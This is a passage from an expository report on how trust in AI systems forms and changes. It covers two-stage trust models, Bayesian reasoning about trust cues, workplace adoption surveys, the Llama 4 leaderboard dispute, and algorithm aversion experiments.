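Johansen and colleagues object that models of this kind "explain, but do not predict". The models list what initial trust can rest on but don't predict when people will attend to which source. They also assume that early risks are modest, because people commit a little at first and more as they learn. Many people can't start small. A loan applicant, for example, may depend on a bank for her house at their first meeting. Johansen and colleagues expected people at greater risk to care more about benevolence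 and integrity. They cite a study in which doctoral students, who depended heavily on their professors, worried about whether the professors cared, while the professors worried about whether the students were capable. So at the same early stage, a bank may mostly want to know whether a product works, while the applicant may mostly want to know whether anyone will treat her decently.

### Siau and Wang's factors

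Siau and Wang applied the division to AI in a short conceptual article. They collected no data of their own, so their factors are suggestions based on earlier literature and examples. They think the trustor's character and the surroundings (including the task, the culture and the two institutional beliefs) affect trust in AI much as they affect trust in a colleague or a company. The technology itself differs, and most of their factors concern it.

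They name five factors in initial trust. The first is representation, the form the system takes. They think people connect more easily with a robot that looks human, or with a robot dog, because dogs stand for loyalty. The second is the image of AI that people have picked up from books and films, often of machines that get out of control. The third is reviews from other users. The fourth is transparency, by which they mean that people can understand how the system works and why it behaves as it does. The fifth is trialability, the opportunity to try a system before adopting it.

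Seven factors then affect continuous trust:

- usability and reliability, including freedom from unexpected crashes
- how smoothly people and the system work together
- sociability and bonding, as when a robot dog recognises its owner
- security and the protection of privacy
- interpretability, so that users can follow the reasons for a result
- fear that AI will replace people's jobs
- agreement between the AI's goals and human goals

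This is a useful checklist, but the article doesn't show how much each factor matters, or that it matters mainly at the stage where Siau and Wang put it. Some placements look arbitrary. For example, a loan officer may fear for her job as soon as she hears that the bank is looking at lending products, long before she uses one. Explanations appear at both stages, as Siau and Wang acknowledge.

The factors also differ in whether they give people a good reason for trust. People can learn from a trial that a product is bad, but they can't learn anything about a robot's software from its resemblance to a dog. A developer who followed the advice on representation could therefore raise trust in a bad robot as easily as in a good one.

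### Cabiddu and colleagues' propositions

*Why do users trust algorithms?* (Cabiddu, Moi and colleagues, 2022) is a longer attempt at the same problem. It reviews 72 articles, selected from 779 search results in business and management journals from 2000 to 2021. The users it considers are managers, analysts and others who make decisions in organisations. It excludes articles written from the customer's point of view, so its model fits the loan officer better than the loan applicant.

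In the proposed two-stage model, initial trust forms during a user's early experiences with an algorithm. It is more likely if the user tends to trust technology in general and expects the algorithm to be useful. It also depends on ability, benevolence and integrity, qualities that people normally look for in one another. Integrity here includes fairness, transparency and accountability. But the more an algorithm acts on its own, the less likely people are to trust it at first, because they want some control over the final decision.

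Other influences become important as users gain experience. Cabiddu and colleagues propose that trust then grows if other people think well of the algorithm, and if users become familiar with it and find it useful in practice. Trust also grows if the algorithm is reliable, performs its intended task and works as users expected, but bias reduces it.

These propositions are based on the idea that people at first treat an algorithm rather like a new colleague, who might be unfair or threaten their independence. As they get used to it, they treat it more like a tool and mainly ask whether it works.

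This may describe a forecasting program well, but it is less clear that it describes a chatbot, because a program that converses in fluent sentences still seems human in some ways however long people use it. The review's search ended in December 2021, before chatbots built on large language models were common. The review left out the customer's perspective, but it draws some of its arguments from studies of mobile payments and online shopping advice, where people risk less than a bank does on a loan.

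Cabiddu and colleagues offer propositions, not findings, and ask other researchers to test the model by following users over time. Each proposition gives the direction of an effect but not its size.

### Where the two models disagree

Reliability comes late in both models, which makes sense because it takes more than a day to observe. The models agree less than one might expect about the rest.

| Influence on trust | Siau and Wang | Cabiddu and colleagues |
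|---|---|---|
| Other people's opinions | Initial | Over time |
| Transparency and explanations | Both stages | Initial |
| Human-like qualities | Both stages | Initial |
| Reliability | Continuous | Over time |
| Usefulness | Not listed separately | Both stages |
| Fairness or bias | Not listed separately | Both stages |
| Security and privacy | Continuous | Not listed separately |
| Chance to try the system | Initial | Not listed separately |

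Part of the disagreement arises because the two models end initial trust at different points. Siau and Wang count trust as initial if people form it before they have any first-hand knowledge. Cabiddu and colleagues also include the early period of use. A bank officer's trust in a lending product during her first week of using it is therefore continuous in Siau and Wang's model but initial in Cabiddu and colleagues' model.

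The two accounts are harder to reconcile on other people's opinions. Siau and Wang are referring to reviews that people read before deciding to adopt a product, while Cabiddu and colleagues are referring to coworkers and friends whose views encourage a person to keep using it. Both can be right about the same bank, because the manager who buys the product reads reviews first, and the officer, who had no say in the purchase, hears what her coworkers think while she is using it. Cabiddu and colleagues also leave room for an effect at the start, since they say only that social influence is likely to matter most over time.

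An experiment suggests that a good reputation can matter both before and after people first use a service. McKnight, Kacmar and Choudhury (2004), in *Shifting Factors and the Ineffectiveness of Third Party Assurance Seals*, asked 343 students to imagine that their landlord would not repair an air conditioner and that a friend had mentioned an advertisement for a legal advice website. Some students heard that one of the country's top 50 law firms ran the site. All the students rated their trust in the business before and after visiting the site to look up their rights. Those who had heard about the law firm trusted the business more before the visit, and the effect was about as strong afterwards.

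The same experiment tested whether the early grounds for trust fade. McKnight, Kacmar and Choudhury expected disposition, structural assurance and reputation to lose influence once the students had seen the site, but found no significant drop. By then, the students' opinion of the site's quality had a stronger influence than these did. When the researchers added that opinion to their statistical model, the model explained 56% of the variation in beliefs about the business, up from 12%, and the effects of disposition and reputation in the model were smaller.

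Both ratings came from one session, and the researchers accept that this may have been too short for the early influences to wear off. The result is also difficult to apply to AI, because "site quality" meant how attractive and usable the site was, not whether its legal advice was correct. The students had used the site but had no experience of how reliable its advice was.

Robert, Dennis and Hung (2009), in *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust*, found a clearer change in an experiment on trust between team members. At first, people based their trust on the categories their teammates belonged to and on their own disposition to trust. Once they knew enough about how their teammates behaved, that behaviour became the main influence. This supports the idea of two stages for trust in people, though a colleague's behaviour is usually easier to observe than a model's accuracy.

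Much of the other research cannot settle the matter. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of Interpersonal Trust*, complained that most empirical studies of trust were "snapshots". If a survey finds higher trust among long-standing users than among new ones, experience may have raised their trust, but it is equally possible that people who distrusted the product stopped using it.

### Three cases that blur the boundary

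Siau and Wang define initial trust as trust without first-hand experience, but one of the causes they list is the chance to try a system, for example through a free trial. This is a contradiction, because anyone who has tried a system has experience of it. Cabiddu and colleagues avoid it by extending initial trust to cover early use, but they do not say when early use ends.

What the bank learns from a trial depends on how it runs the trial, so no number of days is enough by itself. Suppose the supplier tests the product on ten past applicants, and it recommends all ten, who all repaid. A product whose recommendations are right only 85% of the time would manage this about once in five attempts (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20), so the bank learns little from the result. It would learn more by running the product on its own records and checking 200 old loans that the product would have recommended. If 170 of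 those borrowers repaid, the estimate is 85%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points, which is enough to make the bank doubt that the product reaches the 90% threshold in the earlier lending example.

Live use may teach the bank less about the product's accuracy. Borrowers take years to repay or default, so an officer can use the product every day for six months, know how to operate it well and still have almost no evidence that its predictions are right. She would learn more from an afternoon of testing it on old loan records. Those records are incomplete, because the bank knows what happened only to people it lent to, but longer use alone does not fill that gap.

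A customer can be at both stages when a familiar supplier offers a new product. A bank that buys a lending product from its accounting-software supplier has continuous trust in the supplier but only initial trust in the product. People in the bank may also be at different stages, since a manager may have dealt with the supplier for a decade and the loan officer may have joined last month.

The length of a relationship is only a rough guide to how much trust it has produced. Gulati and Sytch (2008) studied relationships between two large American carmakers and their suppliers, and found that trust did not rise steadily with shared history and that there was a period of ambivalence early in the relationship. Shared history produced more trust between partners with similar organisations.

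The division into stages is hardest to apply when a supplier replaces the AI model overnight but keeps the product's name. The screen looks the same and the officer has used it for a year, so she doesn't think of herself as starting again. But what she knows about its accuracy comes from the old model. Cabiddu and colleagues observe that algorithms can change as they learn, which makes them harder to predict. They also propose that familiarity builds trust. If they are right, users may trust a new model they have never used because the product feels familiar.

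The cost can be large. Imagine that the bank made 1,000 loans on the old model's recommendations and 95% of the borrowers repaid, but only 80% of those recommended by the new model will. With a gain of 1 unit on a good loan and a loss of 9 on a bad one, the new model loses the bank an average of 1 unit per loan. If the bank judges the product by its whole record, however, it will see a success rate above 90% until the new model's results include 500 loans:

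(950 + 0.8 × 500) / (1,000 + 500) = 0.90

By then the bank has lost about 500 units, even if it learns each result immediately. If it had started a new record on the day of the change, it would have seen the problem much sooner. It could have kept what it knew about the supplier's honesty, the terms of the contract and perhaps the reliability of the servers, because these did not change with the model. Research on how trust changes with experience covers how much weight people give to new results, but people have to know about a change before they can take it into account.

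### What the distinction is good for

The two stages work badly as a timetable. Customers don't move from initial to continuous trust on a particular day, and the same customer can be at different stages with the supplier, the product and the latest version of the model.

The distinction is more useful as a way of asking what evidence trust rests on. For each thing a trustor depends on, the evidence may be experience of that thing or a substitute, such as a reputation, a resemblance or a guarantee. The lending bank might find that it trusts the supplier's honesty and the product's ease of use from experience, but has only the supplier's word for the product's accuracy with self-employed applicants. It would then know to test that accuracy before relying on the product. *Trust Development During Socialization*, a study of newcomers at work, gives a reason to be selective: people cannot practically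 weigh all the information equally every time they decide whether to trust.

A developer whose customers know only its name has to give them some way to check the product. A developer with experienced customers has to tell them when an update makes part of their experience out of date. Both will find this harder if they measure only the overall level of trust, which can stay the same while the reasons for it disappear.

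Initial trust is sometimes better founded than continuous trust. A loan officer who has seen the results of 30 loans has first-hand experience, but a competent outside test on 10,000 similar loans is much stronger evidence, even for a bank that has never used the product.

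## Trust before use: what people judge by

A bank that has never used a lending product has no results of its own to judge it by, so it relies on trust cues, the signs people use to infer trustworthiness. These include a well-known name, a high benchmark score, a human-like voice, a recommendation, a successful trial and a manager who uses the product herself. Siau and Wang include several of these in their list of factors, but a buyer also needs to know how much to conclude from each.

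### How much a buyer can learn from a cue

Suppose a buyer thinks that half of all suppliers are good and half are bad, and has no idea which kind she is dealing with. The supplier shows her a certificate that 90% of good suppliers hold, but so do 60% of bad ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that this supplier is good:

P(good | certificate) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.60

If 90 of 100 good suppliers and 60 of 100 bad ones hold the certificate, 90 of the 150 holders are good. Seeing the certificate should therefore raise a buyer's confidence that a supplier is good only from 50% to 60%. If just 10 of the bad suppliers held it, 90 of the 100 holders would be good, and her confidence should rise to 90%.

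Good suppliers are equally likely to have the certificate in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the bad ones. Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds. The buyer multiplies her earlier odds that the supplier is good by the percentage of good suppliers with the certificate divided by the percentage of bad suppliers with it. This ratio is 1.5 in the first case and 9 in the second. However impressive a cue looks, it should not change her mind if good and bad suppliers display it equally often, because its ratio is then 1.

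The starting odds matter too. If only one supplier in five is good, even the stricter certificate raises her confidence to 69%. A common certificate can be more informative when it is missing than when it is present. In the first case, 10 good suppliers and 40 bad ones lack it, so a supplier without it has a 20% chance of being good.

Several weak cues can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Two independent cues, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, should together raise a buyer's confidence from 50% to 69%. But if the first cue is a certificate and the second is a recommendation from someone who looked only at that certificate, the recommendation adds no information and the buyer should stay at 60%.

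Buyers rarely know these percentages, but they can ask how hard it would be for a bad supplier to get the same certificate. If bad suppliers later learn what the examiners look for and their pass rate rises from 10% to 60%, a good supplier's certificate becomes much less convincing, even though that supplier has done nothing wrong.

### Human-like design

A human-like design should be a weak cue to a model's quality, because a company can give a bad model a warm voice about as easily as a good one. It might still raise trust. Cabiddu and colleagues draw on a theory that people respond to a technology's social cues as they would to a person's, and so may credit it with human qualities.

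A review by Glikson and Woolley found that trust in robots tends to start low and grow with experience. Trust in chatbots and in AI embedded in other software tends to start high and fall when users find the AI less intelligent than they expected. This is weak evidence that resembling a human raises initial trust, since trust starts high for embedded AI, which usually has no face or voice, and low for robots, which may have a body.

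In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which 3,500 people in ten countries had open-ended conversations with a chatbot. Making the chatbot more human-like led people in every country to attribute more human characteristics to it. But it did not raise trust or engagement everywhere, and design choices that raised them in one country could lower them in another.

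The experiments therefore support the usual claim that human-like design makes people see a machine as more human, but not the assumption that they must then trust it more. Three of the four researchers work at Google, which sells chatbots and would benefit if human-like design were found to be harmless. But the result is also inconvenient for developers who hoped a friendlier chatbot would win trust around the world. Where human-like design does raise trust, that trust is unwarranted under Jacovi and Miller's test.

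### Leaders and explanations at work

Employees often first hear about an AI system from the people who want them to use it. *How do employees form initial trust in artificial intelligence* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 426 people in China about an AI system for human resource management. The experiment compared people who received an explanation of the AI with people who did not, at both low and high levels of trust in leaders.

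In the paper subtitled "hard to explain but leaders help", a trustworthy leader increased both trust in the AI and the intention to adopt it. Explaining the system's benefits and risks had a less simple effect. It changed how strongly other influences affected initial trust and how strongly that trust led to adoption.

Given the study's size, the finding about leaders is the safer of the two. If the four groups were equal, each simple comparison was between two sets of 213 people, which gave an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations. Testing whether an explanation works differently under a trusted leader means comparing two differences, and with the same number of people, the smallest gap that can be detected as reliably is about twice as large. The experiment also measured only people's intentions, not their later behavior.

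Whether employees *should* trust an AI system more because they trust their leader depends on what the leader knows about it. A head of lending who tested three products and rejected two has given her staff some evidence about the third. If a leader praises whatever head office buys, his praise is no evidence of quality, because he would praise a bad product just as warmly. His staff may still have good reason to feel safer if they know he will not blame them for the product's mistakes. In that case, their trust in him is evidence about how the bank will treat them, but not about whether the product is accurate.

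An employer can also let people try a system on a small scale. HKUST Business Review advises organisations to use such pilots to measure employees' trust as well as technical performance. The article gives a first-hand example from professors who had been keen to use AI to grade essays. Their pilots suggested that even if AI made the grades more accurate, students wanted to feel that whoever judged their work cared about it.

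### Why employees don't use the AI they are given

Many people decide against a system without trying it. The polling company Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees in February 2026, and Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports why some of them made little or no use of the AI their employers provided.

| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working as they do now | 46% | 36% |
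| Worry about data privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
| Don't believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

The figures for non-users add up to well over 100%, so many people gave more than one reason. The two groups differ most on ethical opposition and doubts about usefulness, by 18 and 17 percentage points. They differ by only five points on worry about data, which suggests that many people have this worry but use AI anyway.

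Only some of these reasons concern trust. Someone who prefers their current way of working may have no opinion about AI. Doubts about usefulness are doubts about AI's ability, at least at the task in question. A good demonstration might remove them, but it would do little to persuade someone who thinks using AI is wrong.

Some employees may avoid AI because they expect it to work well. *Why your employees aren't using AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that employees in the Gallup data also mentioned fears of being replaced. According to Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, 18% of all US employees, and 23% of those in organisations that had adopted AI, thought it at least somewhat likely that AI or automation would eliminate their job within five years. Evidence that an AI system is highly capable could make these employees more reluctant to use it.

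People who don't use AI may not start just because time passes. In *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, Makridis (2026) followed more than 30,000 US employees in Gallup's panel from 2023 to early 2026. He found that after 2024 the growth in frequent use came from occasional users using AI more often, rather than from new users.

Managers also seem to matter. Where employers provide AI, 78% of employees who strongly agree that their manager supports its use are frequent users, compared with 44% of other employees. Kemp concludes that managers' support is critical to employees' decisions, but the survey can't establish this. Managers may be more supportive in jobs where AI is more useful, and employees in those jobs would use it more anyway. There is a similar gap, 88% to 55%, between employees who strongly agree that AI fits well with their systems and those who don't. Xu and colleagues'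 experiment makes it more plausible that leaders have an independent effect, although it involved only one kind of system in another country.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard dispute

Benchmark scores seem to be among the better cues, because a supplier has to earn them in competition. In April 2025, Meta showed that a real score can still mislead people about the product being offered.

The score came from LMArena, a website also known as Chatbot Arena and now called Arena. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, and leaving ties aside, the chance that model A beats model B is

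1 / (1 + 10^((*s*_B − *s*_A)/400))

where *s*_A and *s*_B are their scores. A model with a 100-point lead should therefore win about 64% of the votes, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%. These scores matter well beyond the website. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, writes that people judge billions of dollars of investment by them.

On 5 April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* introduced Maverick, a model anyone could download, and mentioned that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. That put it in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Meta had tuned the experimental version for conversation and released a different one. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

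Meta replied that it experimented with "all types of custom variants". The head of its generative AI work, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained its models on test questions, and attributed complaints about uneven quality to early technical problems. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports both replies and notes that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules. LMArena still said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. It promised to change its policy and published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results (Willison, 2025).

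Meta had disclosed the experimental version, so a careful reader could have noticed the difference, but few readers are that careful. Willison, who follows AI models closely, told The Verge that the ranking had impressed him and that he was annoyed with himself for not reading the small print. The score was worthless to him because he couldn't use the model that had received it.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He also said he had had almost no involvement with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may not have seen this himself.

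### What private testing does to a score

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the leaderboard had wider problems. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard. They combined data on about two million votes and 243 models. Developers could test many variants privately and publish only the best score. The researchers found that Meta had tested 27 variants this way before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

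Picking the highest-scoring of several variants can raise a developer's score even if the developer improves nothing. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so some variants score too high by chance. If the scores of 27 variants follow a normal distribution, the highest will on average be about two standard deviations above the mean. The gain therefore depends on how widely the scores vary. It is about 20 points if the standard deviation is 10, and about 100 if it is 50.

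Singh and colleagues don't settle that question. Their paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that they chose the spread in the simulation arbitrarily. By LMArena's analysis, the gain is around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it disappears as new votes come in.

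Singh and colleagues also tried private testing on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the difference was within the margin of error, but a developer who could publish the 1069 and discard the 1052 would still benefit from that error. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Their margins of error overlap slightly, so luck may account for some of this gap too.

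LMArena says that testing variants helps developers find their best model when the variants really differ. This is a fair point if the developer releases the winning variant and customers want the same things as the voters. Meta did not release the variant that earned its score. More votes would not have corrected this mismatch, because voters may have preferred the experimental version's answers.

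Customers may also want something that voters don't reward. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's training mixture from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions with an AI judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues point out that its results have a 98.6% correlation with the leaderboard's. That is reassuring for ordinary models, but the correlation may be weaker for a model trained to do well on one of the two.

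They also complained that only a few favoured developers knew they could test many variants. LMArena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test many variants, as far as LMArena's capacity allowed.

### What has changed on the leaderboard

Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. They also asked for fairer sampling and clearer rules for removing models. LMArena has adopted some of these proposals. Under its *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025, if a model was tested anonymously before release, its score is preliminary until enough new votes come in after the release. LMArena also began keeping a public list of retired models.

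Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, deals more directly with what Meta did. A developer that wants a score listed before the model's general release must confirm in writing that it will release an identical model. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. But Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, still lets developers test several variants and withdraw them, and Arena shares those results only with the developer. The new rules make it harder to publish a lucky score or a score for a model other than the one released, but outsiders still can't see how many attempts a developer needed.

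Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 Arena also corrected for two biases in some of its votes, one of which favoured whichever model appeared on the left. In June it added a ranking based on how models behave during real tasks, and in October it added another that tracks failures such as unauthorised actions. Developers may find these rankings harder to influence with a pleasant conversational style, although they could learn to optimise for them too.

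The episode also made people more suspicious of Meta's later scores, even honest ones, because they knew Meta had published a misleading one. When Meta published competitive results for its Muse Spark model a year later, Fortune (2026) reminded readers of Llama 4 and wrote that the new model put Meta back in the race if independent experts confirmed the results.

### When improving a cue improves the product

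Singh and colleagues quote Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. This happens only when there is an easier way to improve the measure than improving the product. Meta apparently found it easier to win votes by tuning a model to chat pleasantly than by improving the model it released. But if a bank tests a lending product on old loans that the supplier has never seen, the supplier can do little to raise the result except make better predictions about that bank's customers.

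Even this test loses value if the supplier gets too many attempts. Suppose it submits 20 versions, each correct on 85% of loans, and the bank tests each on 200 records. Each score has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so if the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be nearly 90% on average. The top-scoring version would seem to reach the threshold in the earlier lending example, although it is no better than the others. The bank can guard against this by testing that version again on new records, where it should score about 85%.

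A developer can also help buyers by improving a cue without changing the product. Suppose a good but unknown supplier pays an independent laboratory to test its product and agrees in advance to publish the result. Buyers can then distinguish the product from worse ones, as long as bad suppliers can't obtain the same result. If the supplier spends the money on a more human-like voice instead, any competitor can copy it, and buyers will know no more about the product.

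## How experience changes trust

A bank that buys a lending product expects it to work to some standard. As the bank uses the product, its trust rises or falls depending on whether the product meets that standard. Researchers have found that some people give up good systems after seeing them make a few mistakes, while others keep following bad ones. The difference depends partly on whether users ever learn the results.

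### Expectations and disappointment

People judge a system partly by comparing it with what they expected. Suppose two suppliers sell banks the same product for assessing loan applicants. It is right 85% of the time, but one supplier promises 95% and the other promises 80%. After a year, the first supplier's customers are disappointed and the second's are pleased, although their results are identical. If loan officers working alone are right only 75% of the time, a disappointed bank that drops the product will make worse decisions. The second supplier's lower promise also puts off some banks that would have benefited from the product.

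People's first expectations of a model can be far too high. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments on how people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. One experiment asked people to predict how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Those who had not yet seen any forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed six. They expected to place 17 themselves, but people placed only about two. The model did much better than people, yet fell far short of their expectations. The business analyst at DeepNetwork similarly expected far too much of the cancellation model.

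### Trust as a running count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe trust as a kind of running count of successes and failures. They represent a person's trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a Beta distribution, a curve whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The predicted level of trust is the mean of the curve:

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds *w*_s to α, and each failure adds *w*_f to β. The starting values of α and β represent what the person thought of the system before using it.

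Suppose a loan officer starts out trusting an AI system as if she had already seen eight successes (α) and two failures (β), so her trust is 8/10, or 0.80. She then sees 14 correct outputs and six wrong ones. If each output counts once, α rises to 22 and β to 8, and her trust falls to 22/30, or 0.73. If each failure counts three times, β rises to 20 and her trust falls to 22/42, or 0.52.

A firmer first judgement changes less with new evidence. A second officer also starts at 0.80, but her opinion carries as much weight as 80 observed successes and 20 failures, perhaps because she has read the results of a thorough outside test.

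| First judgement | Trust at the start | After 20 outputs, failures count once | After 20 outputs, failures count three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 successes, 2 failures | 0.80 | 22/30 = 0.73 | 22/42 = 0.52 |
| 80 successes, 20 failures | 0.80 | 94/120 = 0.78 | 94/132 = 0.71 |

Her firmness is an advantage if her opinion came from a good test, but if it came from a sales brochure, she only takes longer to find out the truth.

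If the system's reliability *r* never changes, trust eventually settles at

*r* *w*_s / (*r* *w*_s + (1 − *r*) *w*_f)

whatever the first judgement was. For a product that is right 70% of the time, this is 0.70 if failures count once but 0.44 if they count three times. In the second case, no amount of further experience will bring the officer's trust into line with the product.

The 90% threshold in the earlier lending example already accounts for the bank losing nine units on a bad loan and earning only one on a good loan. If an officer treats her trust as an estimate of accuracy but counts each failure three times, she accounts for that difference twice. This may seem prudent, but she would end up rejecting any product that was right less than about 96% of the time.

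However, reacting more strongly to failure than to success is not always a bias. If the officer's initial trust is 0.80, equivalent to having seen eight successes and two failures, one success raises it to 9/11, or 0.82, while one failure lowers it to 8/11, or 0.73. The failure changes her trust four times as much, even though both outcomes count equally, because she already expected a success.

### How well the count describes people

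Guo and Yang tested their model on data from 39 people who each completed 100 rounds of a simulated surveillance task. Participants steered four drones while looking for threats, helped by a detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and rated their trust after each round. Guo and Yang fitted the model to 38 participants and predicted the trust of the remaining one, using the detector's record, that person's first ten ratings and one further rating every ten rounds. The average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. For most participants, failures affected trust more than successes did.

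Some participants did not fit this pattern. Guo and Yang call one group "oscillators", whose trust swung widely throughout, and another "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low however well the detector performed. Four participants almost always reported very low trust. A developer who looked only at average trust would miss both groups.

*Lifting Vendor Loyalty Through Trust* (McKnight, Liu and Kim, 2016) tested the common claim that trust rises slowly and falls fast. In the study, 1,766 students each read eight short news items about one technology, such as Facebook or Google's driverless car, and rated their trust after each item. Four items were favourable and four unfavourable. After single items, falls in trust were no larger than rises. Over the whole series, though, students who lost trust changed their ratings more than those who gained it.

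This result fits the saying, but it also fits a running count that gives good and bad news equal weight. The students' average trust started at 6.8 on an 11-point scale, above the middle, and ended at 6.1. Anyone who starts with a fairly good opinion and then hears equal amounts of good and bad news should end up with slightly less trust. Frequent users' trust moved less than other students', as the Beta model predicts for people with a firmer first judgement, although the effect was small. The students were also reacting to news, which may affect them differently from a failure of their own satnav.

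### Abandoning the better forecaster

In four of their five experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues varied what participants saw before choosing a forecaster. Some saw a statistical model's forecasts alongside the true results, some saw a human's forecasts alongside the results, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether the model's or the human's forecasts would determine their bonus. The human was usually the participant, but in one experiment it was somebody else.

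In all four experiments, people who had seen the model at work were less likely to choose it. This cost them money, because the model was better. People's errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's when they predicted the success of business students, and 90 to 97% larger when they ranked the states. Across all five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better, yet people who saw both were among the least likely to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues call this "algorithm aversion".

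In the largest experiment, people who had seen both forecasters correctly estimated their own average error at 8.3 ranks but overestimated the model's, putting it at 6.5 when it was 4.4. They still believed, on average, that the model was better than they were. Among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect predictions, 55% of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

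The evidence is mixed on whether people lose trust in a model because it disappoints their expectations. In a smaller experiment with the same task, people who had seen only the model's results rated its performance at 3.0 on a scale from 1, much worse than expected, to 5, much better, so they apparently weren't disappointed. Another possibility is that people forgive humans because they expect them to improve. Participants thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and at getting better with practice, which would give them a reason to treat a human's error as less predictive of future performance.

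### What a little control does

The same researchers then looked for a way to keep people using the better forecaster (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*). Participants predicted high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test, knowing beforehand that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but 76% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles.

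People were more likely to choose the model when they could adjust its forecasts, but how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. In an online version with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by ten percentiles, 71% by five and 68% by two. Being able to adjust the forecasts still had an effect after people had seen the model's errors. In another experiment, people made ten forecasts using a method the researchers had assigned, learned how far off they had been and then chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been free to adjust the model, 30% chose to rely on it alone, compared with 12% of those who had been required to accept its forecasts.

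An adjustment of two percentiles can barely reduce an error of 17.5. It did not make the model more trustworthy, so the extra willingness to use the model is unwarranted by Jacovi and Miller's test. A developer could presumably use the same method to make a bad model popular. The method is easier to defend when an organisation has tested a model and found it better than its own staff.

Small adjustments may also be the least useful. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a study of supply-chain companies in which experts' large changes to a model's forecasts improved accuracy but their small changes did not. For example, a loan officer who knows that an applicant lost his job yesterday needs to overrule the product's score, and being allowed to shift it by two points would not help her.

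### Early errors and long runs of decisions

Two experiments by Patricia Kahr and her colleagues tracked trust over longer runs of decisions. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid*, people estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI model. The model was either accurate or inaccurate, and its explanations were either human-like or more abstract. Participants trusted the accurate model more. In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) studied isolated errors by a usually accurate model. They argue that people are overly sensitive to such errors, and they examined whether their timing matters.

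In the Beta model, the timing of an error makes no lasting difference, because the formula depends only on the totals. If the first of the 20 outputs in the earlier example is wrong, that error lowers the officer's trust from 0.80 to 0.73. If the last one is wrong, it lowers her trust from 0.76 to 0.73. After all 20 outputs, her trust is 0.73 in both cases. But a University of Zurich summary of Kahr's doctoral research reports that early experiences may anchor people's behaviour. If they do, a bad first week does more damage than the model predicts. According to the same summary, familiarity may help people's trust recover, but it may also lead them to comply without thinking. The thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), concludes that even a technically trustworthy system can fall short if users can't or won't understand its role.

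Early bad luck can also stop someone from gaining more experience with a product. Suppose an officer tries a product on five old loans and gives it up if it is wrong about two or more. Even if the product is right 90% of the time, she has about an 8% chance of dropping it. She then sees no more of its outputs, so she never learns that she was unlucky. An officer who trusts a bad product too much keeps using it, so she at least has a chance to discover that it is bad.

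### Following a language model that is wrong

In most experiments on repeated advice, people learn the correct answer right after each decision. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, users make a decision alone, see the AI's advice and revise their decision. They then learn whether they and the AI were right, and rate their trust from 0 to 10. Outside the laboratory, people often ask an AI system about things they don't know and never find out whether it was right.

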